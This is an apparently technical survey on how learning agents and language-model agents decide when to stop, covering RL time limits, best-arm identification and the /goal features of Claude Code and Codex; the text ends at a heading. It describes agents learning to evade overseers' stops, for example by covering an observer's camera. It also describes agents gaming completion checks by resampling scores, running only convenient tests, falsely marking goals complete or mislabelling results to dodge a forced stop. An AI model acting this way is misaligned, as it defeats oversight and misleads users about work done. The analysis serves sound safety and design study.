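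When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in two-player Pong, their rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator. After a certain number of steps, it began to cycle randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agents' actions, so neither agent could any longer end the rally by missing the ball. The point might still have ended by itself if the ball kept moving, but if the ball stopped, the rally could not end. Pong is the only one of these cases where the end may really have become unreachable, and the cause was a software fault that appears only in very long games. An agent that merely avoids finishing may run long enough to trigger such faults.

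### Time limits the agent cannot see

Most training runs have a time limit, and how the learning algorithm accounts for it affects whether the agent learns to finish. If the agent can't observe the limit and the algorithm treats it as a real end, states that look identical have different values, which Pardo and colleagues call state aliasing. The mistake also undermines experience replay, in which an algorithm learns repeatedly from stored steps. Both problems lead to worse policies and unstable training.

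For example, suppose an agent earns 1 per step at γ = 0.99 and a hidden limit ends every run after a hundred steps. The rest of the run is worth 63.4 at the start and 1 at the last step, but the agent can't tell the two apart. An algorithm that learns from one step at a time is trained on data in which one step in a hundred ends the episode, so it settles on a value of 50.25, the same as if each step had a 1% chance of an outside stop. If the limit exists only in training, the correct value is 100.

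For such limits, Pardo and colleagues recommend treating the cut-off as a truncation and counting the estimated later reward (bootstrapping). In the example, this restores the value of 100. Handling time limits properly improved the performance and stability of existing algorithms across several control tasks.

Correcting the accounting error can reveal that the finishing bonus was set too low. With a bonus of 60, the agent trained with the uncorrected algorithm finishes because 60 is more than 50.25, but the correctly trained agent never finishes because 60 is less than 100.

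Bootstrapping at time limits but not when the task really ends is now routine. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it standard practice, and *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast training code, builds in the distinction. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead lets training runs continue past the nominal limit until the remaining rewards are too heavily discounted to matter. With a maximum reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, getting the error below 1 takes 459 extra steps.

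How the algorithm treats an outside stop also determines whether the agent gains by disabling it. If the algorithm treats the 1% stop as a truncation and bootstraps, running has a value of 100 with or without the stop, so the agent gains nothing by disabling it. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) relies on this property. At every training step, its agents have a fixed chance of going back to the start, whatever they are doing, and the algorithm makes no value update for the jump. The resets change which experiences the agents collect but not which policy is best.

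This works only if the algorithm uses the right state. Burda and colleagues also removed the end-of-episode signal, but they connected death to the first state of the next game, and the agents avoided death because that state was dull. *rl-triton* warns against making this connection by accident. After a truncation, the next value in memory belongs to a new episode, so the algorithm can't use it as the value for the episode that was cut short.

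### Learning to avoid an observer's stops

In the Termination MDP, the model of exogenous termination described earlier, the stops are not random. Tennenholtz and colleagues assume that the observer assigns a cost to each action in each state and adds up these costs over the run. The chance of a stop at any step is

1/(1 + e^(b − total cost))

where b sets how patient the observer is. With b = 5, the chance is about 0.7% per step while the total is zero, 12% once it reaches 3, and 50% at 5. So a passenger who has put up with several hard turns may stop the car over a small one.

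The agent never sees the costs, only whether the observer stops it. It estimates them by finding the values that make the observed history most likely, including the steps where it wasn't stopped. If a car brakes hard a hundred times and nobody intervenes, hard braking probably has a low cost. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error for each action in each state shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. For actions the agent has rarely tried, the algorithm assumes a cost at the low end of what the data allow, which encourages the agent to try them. The algorithm also discounts future rewards more heavily when a stop is likely.

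In a driving game, a designer would want the agent to learn to avoid stops, because it does so by driving in a way that people find comfortable. But the agent learns only from the stops. If it could cover the observer's camera, and doing so made stops rarer, it would learn that covering the camera is a good way to avoid them.

The observer can also become so satisfied that it never stops the agent. The model allows negative costs, which stand for good behaviour that makes up for earlier mistakes. Suppose b is 5, every step costs −0.1, and the run has no maximum length (Tennenholtz and colleagues always set one). A stop is possible at every step, but the chance of one ever happening is only about 6%, so the agent will probably run forever.

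More recent work shows that avoiding stops can conflict with finishing the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft, with an emergency stop whenever the craft descended too fast near the ground. One agent used RLIF, an earlier method that learns only from the stops. It learned to avoid them by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

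According to their analysis, this happens because the stops rule out some behaviour but RLIF scores the remaining policies equally, so hovering does as well as landing. Only the best policy would remain if the supervisor stopped the agent at every departure from it, but a supervisor who steps in only when there is danger leaves many others, including some that never complete the task. The actions to rule out include some that never cause a stop themselves but lead to a state where a stop is unavoidable, much as a trigger-disabling action leads to a dead end.

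The hovering craft, like the boat, could have finished at any time. Pronovost and colleagues' remedy, RIFT, starts from an existing policy and penalises departures from it, so that the agent avoids stops while doing roughly what it did before. RIFT agents learned to land, but the starting policy has to contain some information about the task. When the researchers started from a policy trained only to avoid stops, which landed successfully almost half the time, RIFT made no meaningful difference. The supervisors in all these experiments were simulated, and real people may be less consistent.

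### Waiting for two equal options to separate

A stopping rule can also fail for reasons unrelated to reward. Suppose an agent must find out which of three web page designs gets the most sign-ups, and stop once it is confident of the answer. Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification, and each option is an "arm", as on a slot machine. In the fixed-confidence version, the agent chooses what to sample and decides when to stop, but its probability of naming the wrong option must be at most δ.

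A standard method, Successive Elimination, works like this:

1. Sample every option still under consideration once.
2. Update each option's average and the confidence interval around it.
3. Discard any option whose whole interval lies below that of another.
4. Stop if one option remains, and otherwise go back to step 1.

Suppose three options have true averages of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, with random noise in every sample. Usually the method discards the two worse options and stops. But if the best option's samples happen to be low, the observed averages after fifty samples of each could be 0.4, 1.1 and 1.0, with intervals of ±0.3. The best option's interval then ends at 0.7 and the second option's starts at 0.8, so the method discards the best option. It cannot correct the mistake because it never samples that option again.

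The two remaining options have the same true average. More samples narrow both intervals, but they also bring the observed averages closer together, towards 0.9, so the method keeps sampling without finding the difference it needs to stop.

The number of samples needed grows steeply as the gap narrows. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, proved a lower limit on the average number of samples for any method that always stops and meets its error limit, δ. A bound from Huang, Hou and Tan (2026), in *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention*, puts this lower limit at at least about 3,600 samples when the gap is 0.1, δ is 1% and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. For a gap of 0.01 it is about 360,000, and for a gap of zero no finite number is enough.

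In *Fixing the Loose Brake*, Balagopalan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran Successive Elimination a thousand times on exactly these averages, with δ at 1%, and cut off every run still going after 30,000 steps. All of those runs had already discarded the best option, and the researchers expect that many would never have stopped. They also prove that, for some problems with a single best option, the method has a positive probability of never stopping. Their lower bound on that probability is tiny, on the order of δ¹¹⁸, but they attribute this to a loose proof. In a further experiment with 100,000 trials, the share of runs that failed to stop was far from negligible over a wide range of δ. For KL-LUCB, another standard method, they prove that the chance of never stopping is a constant on some problems.

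These methods still meet their official guarantees. The correctness guarantee used by Balagopalan and colleagues limits the probability that the method stops and gives a wrong answer, so a run that never stops can't violate it. The usual speed guarantee requires only that the method finish by a certain time with probability at least 1 − δ, and doesn't limit how long the remaining runs take. Garivier and Kaufmann use a stricter definition that requires the method to stop with probability 1.

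The agent in the example is not in a dead end by the exact definition, because an extreme run of luck could still make one of the two equal options appear better. The agent would then confidently give a wrong answer. The method's intervals are meant to make such errors rare, so the better they work, the more likely the agent is to wait forever.

### Ways to guarantee a stop

Garivier and Kaufmann describe a closely related danger, in which a bad early estimate can lead a method to abandon an option and so prevent the observations that would correct the estimate. They fix this by forcing the method to keep sampling every option a little.

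Balagopalan and colleagues' algorithm, FC-DSH, restarts in phases, each with twice the sampling budget of the one before. Every phase begins with all the options, including those discarded earlier. It samples them, drops the worse half and repeats this until one is left. The algorithm stops only if the lower end of the winner's interval is at least as high as the upper end of every other option's, including the dropped options. Because each phase starts over, an unlucky discard wastes only that phase, not the whole run.

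Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the chance of their algorithm FC-DSH still running after T samples falls almost exponentially as T grows, so it stops with probability 1. Their second algorithm, BrakeBooster, gives the same kind of guarantee to any existing method that meets mild conditions, by running it repeatedly with growing budgets. Sampling all options equally throughout also has an exponential guarantee, but it wastes samples on clearly bad options. The researchers present their algorithms as proof that such guarantees are possible, not as faster methods in practice.

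A simpler remedy is to accept an answer that is nearly the best. *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* (2024) adds a rule to Successive Elimination that ends the run once the remaining options are provably close together, and picks one of them at random. In the example, this would end the wait between the two options at 0.9. The answer would still be wrong by 0.1, because the rule compares only the remaining options and the best option is no longer among them. Balagopalan and colleagues also show that with a tolerance of ε, the stopping time can still be of the order of the number of options divided by ε², which is around 30,000 samples for three options and a tolerance of 0.01.

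Huang and colleagues let the agent answer "inconclusive". Their method first looks for a large gap between the options, then halves the gap it looks for at each stage, which roughly quadruples the number of samples. It gives up, usually without reporting an answer, if it finds no gap above a preset minimum or if the problem looks too hard. The total number of samples has a fixed upper limit, so the method always stops. Near-ties, where the choice matters least, account for almost all the samples. Their formula for the average number of samples, accurate up to a constant factor, falls by about two-thirds if the agent may answer "inconclusive" 9% of the time on top of a 1% error rate.

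These error rates are averages over the problems the designer expects to meet, so the method may do much worse on a particular near-tie. A designer who needs the same guarantee for every problem can't also have this fixed limit.

### Can an agent be sure that it has finished?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more general version of the problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose an AI has the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. Even after it has made them, it can always do a little better by counting again, because a rational agent never gives zero probability to having miscounted or having faulty sensors.

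Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar argument in a 2017 talk, using the enchanted broom from *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, so it maximises the probability that the cauldron is full. If it is 99.9% sure and has resources to spare, it will use them to become a little surer.

The argument has three premises: the score depends only on whether the task is done, further checks carry no penalty, and certainty never reaches 100%. Suppose the broom starts out 90% sure that the cauldron is full, and each check detects an unfilled cauldron nine times in ten, after which the broom fills it. One check raises the probability that the cauldron is full to 99%, a second to 99.9% and a third to 99.99%. Each gain is a tenth of the one before but never zero, so the broom always has a reason to check again.

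Changing the second premise is enough to end the checking in this example. If each check subtracts 0.001 from the score, the broom stops after two, because a third would add only 0.0009. Discounting also ends the checking if the broom receives its score only when it stops. With γ = 0.99 per check, the discounted score is 0.9 for stopping immediately, 0.980 for stopping after one check and 0.979 for stopping after two, so one check is best. But if the broom scores for a full cauldron whether or not it stops, discounting gives it no reason to stop.

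The agent could instead use a confidence threshold and stop as soon as the probability of success is at least 99%. In the example, the broom would stop after one check. This works because each check is a fresh chance to catch the error. But suppose the broom is 50% sure at first and keeps reading a single water sensor, which has a 2% chance of being stuck on "full". A long series of "full" readings can rule out random errors, but not a stuck sensor, so the broom's confidence can never rise above 1/1.02, or about 98%. It can easily reach a threshold of 95%, but it can never reach 99% unless it finds another source of evidence.

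A confidence threshold does not guarantee that an agent will finish. Successive Elimination, an algorithm for best-arm identification, stops when it reaches a required level of confidence in its answer, but some of its runs never reach it. Lowering that level to 90% would narrow the confidence intervals, but the intervals of two equally good options would still tend to overlap.

A threshold also doesn't limit what the agent does to reach it. Bostrom pointed out that an agent content with a 95% chance of success might still choose an extravagant plan, since that plan also meets the requirement. A threshold ends the checking only if the agent can gather enough evidence to reach it, so the agent also needs a separate limit on effort for when it can't. With a cap of a hundred readings and permission to answer "probably full", the broom with the doubtful sensor would stop at 98% confidence, and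 a person could then check the cauldron.

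## How do language-model agents decide that they are done?

Unlike Soares's broom, a language-model agent usually has no numerical confidence to compare with a threshold, so the decision to stop has to be based on text. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three mechanisms: the model judges its own progress, the scaffold infers completion from the form of the reply, or an outside check such as a test suite decides. According to the paper, few production systems rely mainly on an outside check.

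### What the agent controls under each mechanism

An agent that judges its own progress has complete control over whether its stopping condition is met. In AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, for example, the scaffold prompts the model to judge whether the task is complete and acts on the answer. The model may declare success too soon, or it may keep finding more to verify.

Inferring completion from the reply is simpler still, because nothing checks whether the task is complete. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, as in the run that fixed three failing tests. The agent therefore controls the trigger through the format of its output, sometimes by accident. The loop ends if the model writes "Next I'll run the tests" but doesn't request the test run, and it continues for as long as the model adds a harmless tool call to every reply.

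Even when an outside check decides whether the agent is done, the agent produces the work being checked and often chooses how many times to run the check. Suppose the goal is a Lighthouse score of at least 92 for a web page whose scores average 90 with a standard deviation of 2. Each reading has about a 16% chance of passing. An agent that takes one reading per turn for ten turns has an 82% chance of getting at least one pass without improving the page.

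The agent may also write the check. OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, a guide to long-running work in Codex, suggests a goal in which the agent implements a plan while "creating tests for each milestone", so part of its evidence of success would come from its own tests. Xu and colleagues consider outside checks more robust than the alternatives, but usable only where the output can be verified objectively.

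### Claude Code's /goal command

Claude Code's goal mode uses all three mechanisms. The user types /goal followed by a condition of up to 4,000 characters, such as "all tests in test/auth pass", and the condition also serves as the agent's first instruction. The agent works through a turn, which can include any number of tool calls and ends when the model replies without requesting another. Claude Code then sends the condition and the conversation so far to a smaller, faster model, the evaluator, which returns one of three verdicts with a short reason.

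| Verdict | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Not yet met | The agent starts another turn and takes the reason as guidance |
| Met | Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved |
| Impossible | Claude Code clears the goal and records it as failed, with the reason |

According to Anthropic, the second model is used so that a fresh model, rather than the one doing the work, decides whether the work is complete. Macedo recommends the same separation. But the evaluator runs no commands and reads no files, so it counts as a model as judge, the fourth level of Macedo's five-level ranking. This is true even when the condition is a deterministic check such as "npm test exits 0" (a command that runs a project's tests, and the code it returns if they pass), because the evaluator only reads about the tests.

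This may also explain why Macedo found deterministic tests so common in published loops, while Xu and colleagues believe outside checks are rare. Macedo classified the instructions people give to coding agents, but a scaffold that carries them out may still use a model to judge whether the test passed. A Claude Code user who wants the program's result to directly determine whether the agent is done can write a Stop hook, a script that runs every time the agent finishes a turn.

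A wrong "met" from the evaluator is more serious than a wrong "not yet met", because it ends the run instead of adding one more turn. Suppose the evaluator has an independent 2% chance of wrongly returning "met" after each turn that leaves work unfinished. Over twenty such turns, the chance of stopping too early would be about one in three.

The "impossible" verdict lets a run end when its condition can never be met. The evaluator judges this from the conversation, rather than from a list of states and actions as the backward calculation does. On the support desk with the locked-out monitor, if the agent wrote that it had replaced the credentials and had no permission to reconnect the monitor, the evaluator would have enough information to return "impossible". If the conversation showed only that the queue was clear and the monitor was silent, the evaluator could reasonably return "not yet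 met" turn after turn. The agent can also cause a mistaken "impossible" by describing an ordinary difficulty as insurmountable.

### How the worker affects the verdict

The evaluator has access only to what the agent has put in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate, and to name the check that should do so. For example, when the agent runs the whole test suite, the results appear in the transcript. But if it runs only a convenient subset and reports that the tests pass, the evaluator has to detect from the command that some tests were left out.

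In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026), a software engineer who uses five to ten agents a day, stresses that this evaluator only compares the transcript with the rules in the condition and does not assess the quality of the work. One of Osmani's sample goals asks for a Lighthouse score of at least 92 "as shown by the Lighthouse CLI output", so the worker has to show the program's output and not just claim the score. But the worker still chooses what to measure. In Osmani's example, an agent is satisfied with a page's performance after testing it only on desktop, when the user cares about mobile.

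Text from outside, such as the web pages an agent reads, can also distort its judgement of whether it is done. In tests on eight agents, Xu and colleagues found that misleading text led to 3.57 times as many steps on average. In a separate study of simpler texts, they found that tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical problems, were less affected than open-ended ones.

A limit written into the condition also depends on the agent's reports. Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to bound the run. Claude Code shows the user a count of evaluated turns, but the clause isn't tied to that count. The agent reports its progress against the clause each turn, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the run has reached the limit. If the agent miscounts or stops reporting, the evaluator may have to count the turns from a long transcript.

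A clause limiting the number of turns is useful, but it isn't a hard bound, partly because the worker also determines how long a turn lasts. Twenty turns could take twenty minutes or two days, and the evaluator can't intervene until a turn ends. Claude Code also resets the displayed turn count, timer, and token total when the user resumes a saved session.

If a shell command or a subagent (a helper that the main agent has started) is still running in the background when a turn ends, Claude Code postpones the evaluation until the end of the next turn that finishes with nothing running. This makes sense when the background job is a slow test suite whose result the evaluator will need.

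A development server, which displays a web page while someone works on it, normally runs until someone stops it. The Claude Code team's procedure for checking changes to a web page, which Osmani reproduces, begins by starting such a server. If the agent starts it in the background and leaves it running, the documented rule defers every evaluation, even after the page is finished. The agent can still make evaluation possible by stopping the server, but the goal doesn't include an instruction to do so.

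Anthropic's sample constraint, "no other test file is modified", could refer to the current state of the files or to any edit made during the run. Suppose the agent edits a second test file in its third turn and restores it in the fourth. The correct verdict is "impossible" only if the constraint covers past edits. The transcript shows both the edit and the repair, so the verdict depends on which reading the evaluator applies, and that may change from turn to turn. The evaluator can also miss a violation if a script changed the file without printing anything.

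The user can resolve this by naming a check on the present state, such as whether a comparison with the starting version lists no other test file. Anthropic also suggests the check "git status is clean", but that would not be enough here because Git, the version-control program, reports a clean state as soon as the agent commits its changes, including the stray edit.

### The safeguards in /goal

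Some of Claude Code's safeguards don't depend on the evaluator's verdict. If the agent spends several turns replying to the evaluator without using any tools, Claude Code stops the loop with a warning, leaves the goal set, and lets the user take over. This catches an agent that has run out of things to do while the evaluator keeps sending it back. It probably wouldn't catch an agent that reruns the same failing test every turn, because that is tool use. Osmani's rule of thumb covers this case by saying that it is probably time to stop when the same command gives the same result a third time.

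Claude Code uses check-ins to monitor long background jobs. After thirty minutes of waiting, it sends the agent a list of the running tasks, with instructions to read their output, keep waiting if they are making progress, and fix or stop any that are stuck. The next check-in comes an hour later, and any others follow every two hours. When an interactive session is idle, Claude Code can start a turn by itself to deliver a check-in, but at most three times between the user's prompts.

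With a forgotten development server, the third idle check-in would come three and a half hours after the wait began. If the agent concluded at each check-in that the server was running as it should, the goal would then stay set but unevaluated until the server stopped or someone sent a prompt.

Anthropic identifies most of these changes by version number, without calendar dates, and gives no version for the no-progress stop.

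| Claude Code version | Change |
|---|---|
| 2.1.234 | Check-ins on background work |
| 2.1.236 | Check-ins that start a turn while the session is idle |
| 2.1.239 | Growing intervals for check-ins at the end of a turn, which previously came at the first interval every time |
| 2.1.246 | Limit of three idle check-ins between prompts |
| 2.1.269 | Up to three automatic retries after temporary failures, such as a dropped connection |

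Idle check-ins are a safeguard against endless waiting, but before version 2.1.246 they had no cap. A background task that never finished could wake the agent every two hours for as long as the session stayed open.

Claude Code clears the goal after an error that only the user can fix, such as an exhausted credit balance or a model that is no longer available. It pauses the goal after a usage limit or a similar error that would recur on an immediate retry.

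### Codex: the worker as its own judge

OpenAI added a /goal command to the command-line version of Codex on 30 April 2026. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) calls it OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop, a technique in which a simple script repeatedly gives an agent the same prompt. The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reported that the feature left its experimental stage on 21 May.

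Codex's command of the same name decides on completion differently. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal text is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, and Codex itself uses it to decide whether the task is complete. OpenAI's guide says that Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition", and tells users to think of a goal as a background task that they don't need to monitor.

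*OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, 60ke's Chinese-language walkthrough of the source code, describes a tool that lets the model set a goal's status only to "complete" or "blocked". When a turn ends with the goal still active, Codex normally starts another and inserts a hidden prompt. The prompt instructs the model to treat completion as unproven, to verify it against the current state, and not to redefine success as a smaller or easier task. The model should report "blocked" only if the same obstacle has persisted for at least three consecutive turns.

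These are instructions to the model, so their effect depends on how well it follows them. They address a gap in the original design. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) describes the code as of April 2026, when the only status the model could set was "complete". An agent that got stuck could close its goal only by falsely marking it complete. Otherwise, it could keep working until the budget ran out, or halt by replying without using any tools, which made Codex suppress the next automatic turn until something else happened, such as a new message from the user.

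Claude Code's evaluator is separate from the agent doing the work, but it can't open a file to test a claim. Codex's judge can rerun the tests and inspect the files, but it is the same model that did the work and may share the misunderstanding that led to a mistake. Claude Code's evaluator may return "impossible" after a single turn, whereas Codex is prompted to wait for three. Waiting wastes up to two turns when the task really is impossible, but it gives the agent more chances to get past an obstacle that only looked permanent.

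Codex's optional token budget depends less on the model than Claude Code's turn clause does. According to 60ke, ordinary code adds up the tokens after each tool call and changes the goal's status once the total reaches the budget. Codex then tells the model to summarise its progress and start no substantial new work, and starts no further turns automatically. Users can also pause, resume or clear a goal, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*.

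### AutoGen: stopping rules over messages

The ready-made conditions in AutoGen are ordinary code. After an agent responds, the code receives the new messages and returns either a stop message or nothing, so a condition has no way to report that success has become impossible. (The README of Microsoft's *AutoGen* now sends new users to a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework.)

In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a writer agent and a critic agent, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, work on a haiku about Paris. The team stops after three messages, including the user's task. The first run ends too early, just after the critic asks for a change. When the developer restarts the team, the writer makes the change and the critic approves it. The second run should end there, but only two messages have passed, so the writer gets another turn and uses it to thank the critic.

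The critic's objection was also mistaken, because the critic counted four syllables in the line "Gentle rain whispers", which has five. The writer replaced the line with one the critic had proposed, and the critic approved the result. A separate judge can evidently send an agent back to fix something that was never wrong, even when the supposed fault is as easy to check as a syllable count.

Microsoft then adds a condition that ends the run when a message contains "APPROVE". This lets the critic decide when to stop, but the condition only checks for the word, so "I can't APPROVE this yet" would probably end the run too. Another example avoids this ambiguity by giving the critic an approval function to call.

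Conditions also keep their state until something resets them, which can affect when a team stops if a developer joins two conditions with "and". Suppose a team must produce ten messages *and* obtain the critic's approval. If the critic approves in the fourth message and withdraws the approval in the seventh, the team still stops at the tenth, because the approval condition stays met once the critic has approved. "No other test file is modified" has the same ambiguity between what has happened at some point and what is true now, but here the code counts the past approval.

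### When a team finishes but nobody submits

A team of agents can run out of work without ending the run. *DIG to Heal* studies general-purpose agents that divide a task among themselves without fixed roles. An agent can respond to a message, pass it on, discard it, wait, or submit the team's final answer, and only a submission ends the run. The paper calls it "missing termination" when no work is left but no agent submits within a set time. Perhaps each agent leaves the submission to another. The stopping condition can still be met, because any agent could submit at any moment.

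Software outside the agents can detect when they have no work left but haven't submitted an answer, without understanding the task. It records which messages each agent received, what the agent did with them and which new messages it sent, and uses this graph to determine whether any work is outstanding. If none is, the software adds that information to a message. The run still depends on an agent to act on this hint and submit the answer. If an agent submits while work remains, the software sends it a note about the unresolved items.

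In a trial with twenty agents, the software found one missing termination, four early submissions and eight cases of repeated effort. The team produced a valid answer in under 70 seconds with the software's interventions, but no result within 120 seconds without them. This was a single case study, and results were more mixed in tests with teams of four, averaged over ten runs. On a two-stage task, the interventions reduced the error by 44% and the running time by 28% when all the agents had the same capacity. When capacities differed, the error fell by only 18% and the running time rose by 58%.

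Agents can also undo each other's work. Suppose two Claude Code sessions share a codebase. The goal of one is "every file is under 300 lines", and the goal of the other is "every function has an explanatory comment". The first agent deletes comments to shorten the files, and the second adds them back.

The outcome depends on what each agent checks and when. If the first agent reaches its goal while the files are short, Claude Code clears that goal and doesn't restore it. The second agent then adds its comments and reaches its own goal. Both sessions record a success, although many files are over 300 lines again.

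A supervising scaffold could instead require both conditions to hold at once and send an agent back to work whenever its condition fails. That prevents the false success, but the two agents may alternate forever. Both conditions can still be met, because the first agent could split the long files instead of deleting comments. Giving both conditions to a single agent would make that solution easier to find, since the conflict would appear in one transcript, which would also make it visible to the evaluator.

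## What do agents do when completion is out of reach?

An agent's own actions can make completion impossible, as happened when the support agent replaced the monitor's credentials. Outside events can also do this, such as a search index going stale or a colleague writing a test that contradicts the specification. In either case, the agent can keep working, make the check pass without doing the task, or report failure.

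### A search tool that returns nothing useful

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose search tool had silently stopped working. Each question came with its own ten-paragraph knowledge base, and answering it required facts from two of those paragraphs. An agent had eight actions to search the knowledge base, look up keywords and submit an answer.

The researchers simulated a fault by replacing the tool's results with paragraphs from other questions' knowledge bases. In some runs every result was useless. In others the tool recovered after one, two or three failures, failed from the third result onwards, or worked throughout. An agent would therefore do badly if it always gave up at once or never gave up.

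When the tool fails every time, the agent can't find the evidence it is looking for. It can still submit an answer from memory, and that answer is sometimes right, so the agent is not strictly in a dead end.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven agents: four open models with about 7 to 32 billion parameters, two Claude models, and Search-R1, a small model trained by reinforcement learning to search. The main test used 300 questions (100 for Claude Sonnet 5), with up to 2,100 runs per model in each condition. To learn how an agent judged each result without affecting its run, the researchers copied the conversation, asked in the copy whether the last result was useful, and discarded the reply.

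The models rated 97–100% of a failing tool's results useless. Most could also recognise a good result, since four of the five models in one check rated 77–98% of the relevant paragraphs useful on first sight, though Qwen2.5-7B rated only 57% useful. But after five useless results in a row, most of the agents almost never stopped to answer. The table shows how the agents behaved when the tool failed throughout, including the effect of a rule, described below, that forced them to stop.

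| Model | Answered after five results it judged useless | Correct answers, unaided | Correct answers, forced to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 122 questions | 4.3% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 282 | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 292 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 284 | 2.7% | 26.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 284 | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not recorded | 40.0% | 51.0% |

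Claude Haiku 4.5 lost the most by continuing. When the researchers made it answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 of the 284 questions right. Claude Sonnet 5 did much better than Haiku without a forced stop and answered 69 of its 100 questions. But it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the forced stop took effect in a separate run.

Perhaps the agents expected further searching to help. The researchers asked three of the small models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing. The other two often continued even when their own estimates favoured answering. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of 595 such points, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443.

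### Telling an agent to stop and making it stop

The basic prompt left out the eight-action limit and the fact that a missing answer counted as wrong, so some of this persistence may have been reasonable. Zhang and colleagues therefore added this information in several ways.

When told the budget and the scoring and shown a countdown, the three small models answered far more often. But when a tool was failing, 51–79% of their answers came on the last action. With sixteen actions instead of eight, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The number of tool calls roughly doubled, and the success rate didn't improve. These agents were waiting for the deadline, so they might never stop in a loop without one.

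To separate the effect of evidence from the effect of time, the researchers compared decisions at the same step in two groups of runs. In the first, the agent had judged every result useless. In the second, the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. An agent that acts on accumulated failures should answer more often in the first group, but the unaided open models answered 2 to 11 percentage points less often. Some of that gap could come from agents sensibly answering once they had found something. After allowing for this, the researchers still found no tendency to stop as useless results accumulated.

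Other prompts had mixed effects. Qwen3-8B answered too early when it was allowed to answer from memory. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. Telling the models to stop after five useless results in a row worked only partly for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, and not at all for the other two. Showing the small models a running count of their useless results did not make them stop at the limit either.

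Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, in which the model generates lengthy reasoning before acting, raised the share of questions it answered from 11% to 97% when its tool was failing. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model in this mode also answered 47% of questions before receiving any real result.

An agent might also persist because it has nowhere else to look. The researchers therefore gave the open models a slower backup search that always worked. The two Qwen3 models usually switched to it early, often after the first useless result. But by the fourth action, Qwen2.5-7B had switched to it on 49% of questions and Llama-3.1-8B on only 17%.

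Forcing a stop was more reliable. After the agent judged five results in a row useless, the scaffold blocked search and lookup for one turn, so the agent could only answer. Averaged over all six patterns of failure and recovery, success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open models in the table. In a second task, checking 292 factual claims, success rose by 12.9 to 20.1 points for the small models, partly because even a random guess is right half the time.

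Stating a budget worked about as well as forcing a stop for three of the four open models, and considerably better for Qwen2.5-7B (32.8% success against 23.7%). The main advantages of forcing a stop are therefore that it saves calls and doesn't depend on a deadline. Combining the two worked well.

The scaffold enforces this rule, but the agent can keep it from triggering because the scaffold counts the agent's own judgments. Any reply other than "useless" resets the count, so an agent that called every fifth bad result useful could search indefinitely. A simple program that counted a result as useless when it shared few words with the question did about as well without relying on the agent's judgment.

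The rule can also make an agent give up too soon. When the tool recovered after exactly five failures, forcing a stop cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. The right threshold depends on how long real tools take to recover, which this experiment can't establish.

### Predictions that failed

Zhang and colleagues wrote down their predictions before the relevant test runs, though they did not deposit them with an outside registry. Most held, including all nineteen in a repeat on 300 fresh questions. The main failures were these:

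| Prediction | Where it failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing a stop raises average success | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.2 points higher, but not significant (p = 0.051) |
| It costs less than 5 points if the tool works or soon recovers | Qwen3-8B, after one and three failures | The data allow losses of 5.7 and 6.0 points |
| It beats permission to answer from memory | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.3 points higher, but not significant (p = 0.055) |
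| It beats showing a running count | Qwen2.5-7B | The count did 12.3 points better |
| The typical answer still comes at the sixth action when the budget doubles | Qwen2.5-7B | It came at the second |
| With permission or a stated budget, agents don't answer more often after longer failures | Qwen3-32B | It did, but comparisons at the same step found no effect |
| A rule or price in the prompt doesn't tie stopping to the evidence | Llama-3.1-8B (rule), Qwen3-32B (both) | It partly did |
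| A rule in the prompt does about as well as a forced stop | All four open models | 3.1 to 6.1 points lower |
| Search-R1 can tell useful results from useless ones | Search-R1 | It called 89% of real results useless |
| Search-R1 rarely answers after five useless results | Search-R1 | It answered on 29 of 165 questions |

Several of these failures involve Qwen2.5-7B, which often answers too early, so a rule against searching too long does little for it. The result for Claude Sonnet 5 matters more because it was the strongest model tested and the only one whose unaided stopping partly followed the evidence. The sample of 100 questions was too small to show whether forcing it to stop helps overall. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-sol, were used only to label data, so the experiment doesn't show how the best current models would behave.

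### Passing a test that contradicts the task

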